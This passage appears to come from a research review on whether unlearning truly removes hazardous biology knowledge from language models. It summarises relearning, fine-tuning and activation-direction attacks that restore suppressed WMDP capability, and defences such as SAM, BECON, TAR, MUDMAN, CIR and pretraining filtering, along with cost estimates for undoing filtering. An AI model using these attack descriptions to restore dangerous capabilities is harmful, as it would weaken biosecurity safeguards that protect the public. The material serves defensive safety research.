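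Shortcuts may explain part of a recovery in the forum study. Training on school mathematics problems raised the study's gradient difference model from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP biology, but also raised its MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%. The model had been unable to answer questions on any subject, and the training restored that general ability. Mathematics problems cannot have taught it virology, so some knowledge of biology had probably survived unlearning, but the model could have gained many of the 28 points by eliminating wrong answers.

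The conclusion that unlearning mostly hides knowledge holds even when shortcuts are taken into account. Deeb and Roger's strongest evidence includes questions about the dates of historical events, where every option is a year, so a model can't use length to pick the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, as measured on the stricter biology tests. But a recovery from 29% to 46% on the full biology test should be given less weight than it usually gets.

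### Novices in a laboratory

Even a model that explains its answers correctly may not help someone carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on this, a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

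The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to give a precise result on this measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

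Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with the models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pools the tasks estimates that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The estimate still makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people and these models.

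The participants' experience helps explain why models with strong benchmark scores did not help them complete more of the work. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching it. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

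The trial's participants used models that were far stronger than Zephyr-7B and still had all their biology knowledge. If those models gave novices little help, an attacker who restores an unlearned Zephyr-7B to its original score of 64% has gained very little that would be useful in a laboratory.

That inference covers only novices. A trained biologist could spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and do the manual work without instruction, so the same model might help them more, or they might need it less. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them have both been improving. The study could also overstate the risk, because they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

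### Evidence from models with open weights

A developer about to release a model's weights has to consider how people will modify the model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but it did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

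The test addresses danger more directly than a recovery score does, because it measures what the altered model can do and compares it with models whose risks have been assessed. o3 was also one of the models that participants in the laboratory trial could use. But OpenAI was judging its own product. A comparison with other open models can also show only that a release adds little to what is already available, so each new release could pass while the overall capability of open models rises.

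Open-weight models had improved a great deal by October 2026. In an interview published by RAND, a US research organisation, RAND researcher Steph Guerra said that the open-weight models her team had evaluated were quite comparable to the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She was referring to safeguards that make a model refuse certain questions, not to unlearning. Still, an attacker looking for hazardous biology has easier targets than an unlearned model, unless the developers of capable open models widely adopt unlearning.

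Guerra also cautioned that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and each stage has its own technical and practical obstacles. She said it is hard to test how much a model would help with the whole sequence, so researchers rely on tests of parts of it. In August she had told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that AI capabilities in biology were advancing very fast but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

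That judgment would be more reassuring if developers tested open models more thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for models that anyone can modify, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. So there is little public evidence about what most of these models can do once someone has tampered with them.

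### Too high or too low?

There are good reasons to think that recovery scores overstate the danger. WMDP's multiple-choice questions are designed to be close to hazardous knowledge without containing it, and a model can answer many of them by eliminating wrong options. An attacked model may also choose the right answer without being able to explain it. Even accurate explanations seem to have given novices only modest help with laboratory work.

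There is also a good case that the recovered scores understate the danger, because most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B or Llama 3 8B, which are small, old models. An attack that only cancels suppression can restore no more than the original model had. Restoring Zephyr-7B therefore creates no new danger, since anyone can download the original. The same attack on a much stronger unlearned model could give an attacker something useful. A stronger model would probably also be better at turning recovered facts into a usable explanation, so the gap between choosing correct multiple-choice answers and explaining the material may be a weakness of these particular models, not lasting protection.

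WMDP scores may not reflect that change. Several open models already score around 80% or more on its biology questions, which leaves little room to distinguish a model that recalls facts from one that can plan and troubleshoot. The questions also don't test what a model can do with software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents built on language models could perform initial interactions with specialised biological tools, which might lower the expertise a person needs to use them. This ability could improve without changing a model's score on four-choice questions.

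These arguments are about different quantities, so both can be right. A recovery score estimates how much of the original model's knowledge an attack brings back. How dangerous that knowledge is depends on the original model and on who is using it. Multiple-choice tests are adequate for estimating recovery if researchers correct for guessing and use the stricter versions. To assess the danger, someone would have to unlearn hazardous biology from a current, capable model, attack it, and compare the result with the original on open-ended tasks, ideally with people attempting harmless laboratory work. None of the main recovery experiments did this.

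## Can hazardous knowledge be removed so that it stays removed?

Training on a few examples is enough to undo NPO or RMU. Several groups have tried to make this harder, each starting from a different explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Most of them tested their own defences, so their results call for some caution. A defence can survive an attack that its developers prepared for, or one that stops after a few dozen examples, and still fail against a different or longer attack.

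### Flatter minima

Fan and colleagues blame the sharp minimum in which NPO leaves a model, where small changes to the weights bring the forgotten text back. Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing technique that looks for weights whose close neighbours also do well. SAM minimises the worst value of the forget loss $L_f$ within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_f(\theta + \delta) \approx L_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

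The approximation takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, towards recovering the knowledge. In training, the program computes the gradient after this trial step and uses it to update the original weights. If this succeeds, the unlearning should survive any weight change smaller than $\rho$, but the formula doesn't cover larger changes.

SAM helped little against a longer attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama 3.1 8B, with up to a hundred passes of training on the facts in $T$ before testing on the separate facts in $V$. NPO's biology score rose from 25.9% to 66.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.0%. With SAM added, it rose from 29.2% to 61.9%. On cybersecurity, SAM made no difference, and both versions ended at about 57%. Fan and colleagues had found a clear benefit from SAM, but against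 much briefer training.

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, combine SAM with a fix for a separate problem, which is that gradient ascent has no stopping point. They train the model to do well on the retain set subject to a constraint $E \ge \alpha$, where $E$ measures forgetting (the prediction error on the forget set, for instance) and $\alpha$ is the level that counts as enough. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets how hard the training pushes on the forget set, and each step updates it:

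$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu(\alpha - E)\big).$$

Suppose $\alpha = 10$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. If $E$ is 7, the multiplier rises to 0.5, which gives forgetting more weight in training. If $E$ is 13, the multiplier drops to zero, and the program trains only on the retain set until $E$ falls below 10 again. SAUL measures $E$ at the nearby weights most favourable to recovery, so the constraint should also hold after small changes to the weights.

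On Zephyr-7B, SAUL brought accuracy on both WMDP subjects to within two percentage points of chance and lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 54.2%. Choi and colleagues warn that stability under small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to adversarial prompts or recovery attacks. Their result is good evidence that unlearning can do less damage to a model's other knowledge, but it provides little evidence about whether the hazardous knowledge stays removed.

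### Slowing the attacker's training

Model immunization tries to make the gradient useless to an attacker who fine-tunes the model. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) try to place the released model on a plateau, where small changes to its weights in any direction barely affect the loss on harmful text. Their method, BECON, estimates how much a single step of harmful training would lower that loss and penalises the model for that drop.

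BECON also tries to raise the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the attacker's loss. Picture a long valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. A step short enough not to overshoot the sides makes little progress along the floor. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, theory guarantees that after $t$ steps the squared distance to the attacker's goal has shrunk by at least the factor

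$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t.$$

After 100 steps this is about 0.00003 when $\kappa = 10$, and 0.99 when $\kappa = 10{,}000$. Earlier work on immunization relied on this formula alone. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is only an upper bound on the remaining distance, so training can still be fast when $\kappa$ is large. Their experiments support this. In a test that imitates a customer hiding harmful examples among ordinary training data, the undefended model gave harmful replies 23.9% of the time. Raising the condition number alone lowered this to 20.1%, promoting the plateau alone lowered it to 10.4%, and doing both lowered it to 3.7%.

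They then added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B and tried to restore the model's hazardous biology knowledge. After three passes through the relearning data, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26% to 51% with plain NPO but stayed at 26% with BECON. (The paper reports these results as "unlearning effectiveness", which is one minus accuracy.) In a separate test with 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 63% with plain NPO, about the same as the original Zephyr-7B, and 36% with BECON.

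The difference is large, but an attack with sixty examples is very small, and this one was not designed with the plateau in mind. The same paper includes a harder test on another problem, in which an attacker trains Llama 2 7B only on harmful instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for BECON and two older defences.

| Passes through the harmful data | BECON | Representation noising | TAR |
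|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 16.3 | 50.6 |
| 20 | 27.5 | 15.7 | 54.5 |
| 50 | 50.2 | 43.4 | 55.1 |
| 100 | 52.5 | 55.8 | 54.9 |

The choice of defence hardly matters by the last row. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and that current open-weight defences seem to share this limit. The experiment tested willingness to answer harmful requests, not knowledge of biology, so it doesn't show how soon that knowledge would return to their unlearned Zephyr-7B. But it makes it doubtful that the 0.74 would hold against a patient attacker.

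### Training against simulated tampering

TAR includes the attack in the training. The program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on forget text as an attacker would, and works out which weight changes would make the tampered copy worse at the hazardous task. It then applies those changes to the original. In symbols, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{resist}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_R(\theta),$$

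where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low if the attacked model still lacks the capability, and $L_R$ is the usual retain loss.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest why this might work. Ordinary unlearning may leave the hazardous computation dormant in the network. A dormant computation doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is zero and further unlearning can't change it. Fine-tuning the copy reactivates the computation, so the next gradient can alter it. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence that unlearned knowledge usually remains intact but blocked.

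Other groups' tests of TAR have had mixed results. It largely withstood the tampering attacks that Che and colleagues ran, but left the model barely able to hold a conversation. In the immunization experiment, it was the weakest of the three defences from the start. That comparison came from the developers of a competing method and used harmful instructions, so it is weak evidence of how well TAR prevents recovery of hazardous biology knowledge. Neither group designed an attack specifically against TAR. TAR is also limited because its training prepares the model only for the kinds and lengths of attack that the developer simulates.

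### Changing fewer things

Sondej and colleagues keep the simulated attacker and address the damage. Most methods let unlearning disrupt the model and then repair it by training on the retain set. MUDMAN avoids making the disruptive changes. For each weight $i$ it compares the unlearning gradient $g_{u,i}$ with a running average of the retain gradient $g_{r,i}$:

$$g_i = \begin{cases} g_{u,i} & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(g_{u,i}) = \operatorname{sign}(g_{r,i}), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

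A step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by approximately $-\eta \sum_i g_{r,i}\, g_i$. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so to a first approximation no step increases the retain loss. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length, because otherwise the gradient shrinks late in training and unlearning stalls.

In tests on three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters, MUDMAN beat TAR by 40%. The comparison left out TAR's usual first stage, representation noising. The model in the biology test also had only modest knowledge to remove, scoring 43.5% without any unlearning. A bigger concern is that the developers tuned each method against the same fixed relearning attack, running hundreds of trials to find the settings that survived it best. Both methods had this advantage, so the ranking may well be fair, but this is the reverse of an adaptive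 attack, in which the attacker tunes the attack to the defence.

MUDMAN worked best when it changed only the weights that feed into each layer's neurons. Sondej and colleagues think this is because changing those weights can switch a neuron off, which prevents gradient-based training from updating its incoming or outgoing connections. If they are right, MUDMAN may resist relearning partly by making knowledge inaccessible to fine-tuning while leaving the outgoing connections intact. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether the capability is gone or just harder to recover, and recommend using Deeb and Roger's test to check.

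*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* ran that test on Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a related method that two of MUDMAN's developers proposed later in 2025, and on an extension called minor component unlearning (MCU). Both methods build on the observation that a model's activations on forget text vary mainly along a few dominant directions, which all the texts share. The rest of the variation is spread over thousands of minor directions and differs from text to text. Most unlearning methods mainly change the activations along the dominant directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change.

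A simplified analysis in the paper gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ after $t$ steps:

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 t},$$

with $c$ a constant. Take one direction with a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5% along the second. This would also explain why training on the facts in $T$ brings back the facts in $V$. The two sets have no facts in common, but their texts share the dominant directions, so repairing those for one set repairs them for the other.

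CIR removes the dominant directions from each unlearning update, and MCU removes them from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The best results came from adding both to MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the output of each layer's feed-forward block to be at right angles to its output before unlearning. Models seem to store many facts in these blocks. The table shows results on WMDP biology for Llama 3.1 8B.

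| Method | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after training on $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| NPO | 51.9% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The model in the last row still scored near chance after the same attack that fully restored NPO's biology score, and unlearning had lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. The attack was also long, whereas the immunization test used only a few dozen examples.

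CIR accounts for most of the improvement, lowering the relearned score from 58.8% to 29.7%. MCU lowered it by a further 3.3 points, or about one question, since $V$ held only about 29 of the 144 biology questions. With so few questions, the margin of error could be as much as 16 points either way, though the paper scores the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices, which should reduce the noise. On cybersecurity, CIR with MCU ended at 31.6%, but CIR with SAM did better, at 28.5%, a result that appears only in the appendix. MCU also lowered the relearned score on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, two models from other developers, so its small advantage is probably real.

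Unusually, this work also includes an attack designed around the defence. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on $T$, which directly targets what MCU changes. After this attack, the biology score reached 28.0%, compared with 64.7% for a model unlearned with gradient ascent. That is encouraging, but the same people built the defence and the attack. The attack was also no stronger than ordinary relearning against gradient ascent, and only slightly stronger against CIR. The paper leaves jailbreaks to future work and doesn't report the effect of removing directions from the activations, the attack that restored all the biology performance RMU had removed. MLP Breaking acts on activations much as RMU does, so independent researchers should test that attack before anyone concludes that the knowledge is gone.

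### What resistance costs

Choi and colleagues compared four unlearning methods after tuning each to bring Zephyr-7B close to chance on both WMDP subjects. The original model scored 58.1% on MMLU. SAUL, Sharp Min–Max and BLUR (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name) each reduced that to about 54%, a loss of about four points. Fan and colleagues' sharpness-aware method, which is meant to resist relearning, reduced it to 41.4%, a loss of nearly 17 points.

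Choi and colleagues suggest only that aggressive robustness can reduce general performance at the setting they tested. The four methods differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of robustness. The resistant method, unlike the others, also has a reported spread of exactly zero over five runs, which is odd for independent training runs. Fan and colleagues' plain NPO model, without SAM, had already fallen to 44% on MMLU. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, adding SAM to NPO slightly raised the biology model's MMLU score, from 51.9% to 53.4%. Flatness may therefore do little harm to general performance, and most of the damage may come from the unlearning method it is added to.

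CIR is the best evidence that a method can both preserve a model's general performance and make it more resistant to attack. It raised RMU's MMLU score by 18 points while making the model a little harder to attack. This makes sense if the changes that disrupt a model are largely the same shared, dominant ones that an attacker can easily reverse, since avoiding them would then help with both.

MMLU is a narrow measure of unlearning's side effects, though. Nguyen and colleagues found that BECON lowered the MMLU score of Llama 2 7B by only half a point, but lowered its scores on two other tests of general ability by three to five points. The model also learned school mathematics less well afterwards. That last loss is important for open-weight models, because people download them largely to train them further. A small change in the MMLU average could also hide a collapse in virology, as it did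 with early RMU, and the results for CIR and MCU don't include scores by subject.

### Copying the model into fresh weights

All these defences start with weights that contain the knowledge, whereas Lee and colleagues start with new ones. In their Korean experiment, the copy trained from random weights had almost no head start. They therefore propose suppressing the knowledge in the trained model (the teacher) by any method that works on its outputs, then training a fresh model (the student) to imitate it.

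Deeb and Roger's criterion helps explain why this should work. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $O$ the teacher's outputs during the imitation and $S$ the student's weights. The student starts from random numbers, so whatever it knows about $Y$ must have come through $O$ (assuming the text used for the imitation doesn't state the answer). A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

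$$I(S; Y) \le I(O; Y).$$

The student can't learn more about the answer than the teacher's outputs reveal, however much the teacher's weights still contain. Suppression, which is all that most unlearning achieves, is therefore enough, as long as the suppression doesn't itself give the answer away. If gradient ascent has made the right answer conspicuously improbable, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities will learn that pattern, which still identifies the answer.

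The drawback is having to train a second model, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that needs less computing. It adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights and trains this damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. More noise destroys more hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining takes. The inequality gives no guarantee for this version because part of the original weights survives, so its robustness has to be tested with attacks. Lee and colleagues ran relearning attacks themselves, and their clearest results are on small models that had to forget a language or arithmetic. They report that the method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

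Few developers would spend more than half the cost of retraining a model just to remove some virology knowledge from it. But many already train small models to imitate large ones, because small models are cheaper to run, and unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The most direct way to prevent a model from hiding hazardous knowledge is to keep that knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users access the model through interfaces the developer monitors. For open-weight models, they filtered the pretraining data instead. They used a keyword list to find documents that might concern dangerous biology, then a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The 6.9-billion-parameter models they pretrained on the remaining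 data kept their general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They report that the models resisted attacks up to this size, whereas earlier defences fail within several hundred steps. The developers also ran this attack themselves, but that matters less here than it does for unlearning, because a filtered model has no knowledge-hiding mechanism for a clever attacker to find and disable. The attacker has to teach the model the knowledge, so the defence should be judged by how much text and computing that takes.

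O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 steps as the amount of training the models withstood. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) instead treat them as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run takes roughly ten hours on a single data-centre processor and costs about 50 dollars. A defence that multiplies the attacker's work by ten or more is a real improvement, but the attack took very little work to begin with.

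The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a language model. Collecting 300 million tokens on dangerous biology takes a lot of work, and someone who has done it already has the information in some form. Training gives the attacker a model that can find and explain things in that text, which may still be useful to someone who couldn't understand the papers alone.

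An attacker can also get around the filter without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance after a search tool fetched it. Filtering kept certain facts from the models but didn't weaken their ability to read and reason. RMU reacts to hazardous words in the prompt, so it might prevent this for users who can't change the weights. If the weights are open, an attacker could remove that protection first and then supply the documents.

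How much hazardous knowledge filtering keeps out depends on the filter. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then pretrained new models on the rest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that this lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance while preserving useful abilities, so about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy remained. Some of that may come from documents the classifier missed, some from ordinary science that allows a good guess, and some from test-taking shortcuts that also inflate scores on WMDP.

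Filtering also has a practical disadvantage, because a provider that wants to serve vetted virologists must pretrain a second model that has the hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues, among others, are working on an alternative that confines this knowledge to a small set of weights during pretraining. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and keep them in a restricted one.

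### A test on protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein, and developers usually release their weights. The models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, and filtering is the usual safeguard against this. Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere, tested how well filtering works.

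They pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same amount of data, with and without viral proteins. Each filtered model therefore had an unfiltered counterpart, the kind of control that most unlearning experiments lack.

The filter selectively weakened predictions about viral proteins. In one test, a model ranks mutations by their effect and is scored on how well its ranking correlates with laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect correlation. Filtering lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it practically unchanged on other proteins. The effect was also greater in larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved viral predictions only 36% as much with filtering as without it, while predictions for other proteins improved equally in both cases. The losses were uneven across viruses,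 however. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences, and was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse.

They then trained the filtered models on the proteins excluded from pretraining. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on one processor, costing 47 to 79 dollars, to match its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral sequences. Matching it on mutations cost about a third as much. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this training took less than half a percent of the computing used in pretraining. A 650-million-parameter model lost only a little of its ability on other proteins.

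Restoring a larger model costs more, but the sums are tiny at every size. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective at selectively reducing performance but not durable against an attacker with modest computing and the right data. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the earlier language-model work, said in the University of Oxford's announcement of it that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That holds for the attacks his team tried, but the protein results count against it as a general claim about filtering, because a model that has never seen a subject can still learn it.

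Unlike most unlearned models, these protein models recovered the missing knowledge only because someone trained them on the material that had been filtered out. Filtering may therefore have met a strict standard of removal and still offered little protection against a person who had that material.

There is some doubt about whether filtering meets that standard in biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) examined models trained on DNA. Developers of these models often leave the genomes of dangerous viruses out of the training data. Scale AI, which took part in the research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. A model could have inferred some of this knowledge from related organisms that remained in the data. Measuring how much the filter removed requires an otherwise identical model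 trained on unfiltered data, and Maiwald and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on Evo 2, a widely used open DNA model, lacked one.

The protein study gave the attacker a large advantage by using exactly the sequences that the filter had removed. That is fairly realistic for proteins, because the sequences come from a public database. Hazardous text is more scattered, and some of the most useful knowledge may never have been published, so filtering a language model's training data could be harder to undo than the 80-dollar figure suggests. How much harder depends on how difficult the missing text is to find, which testing the model can't measure.
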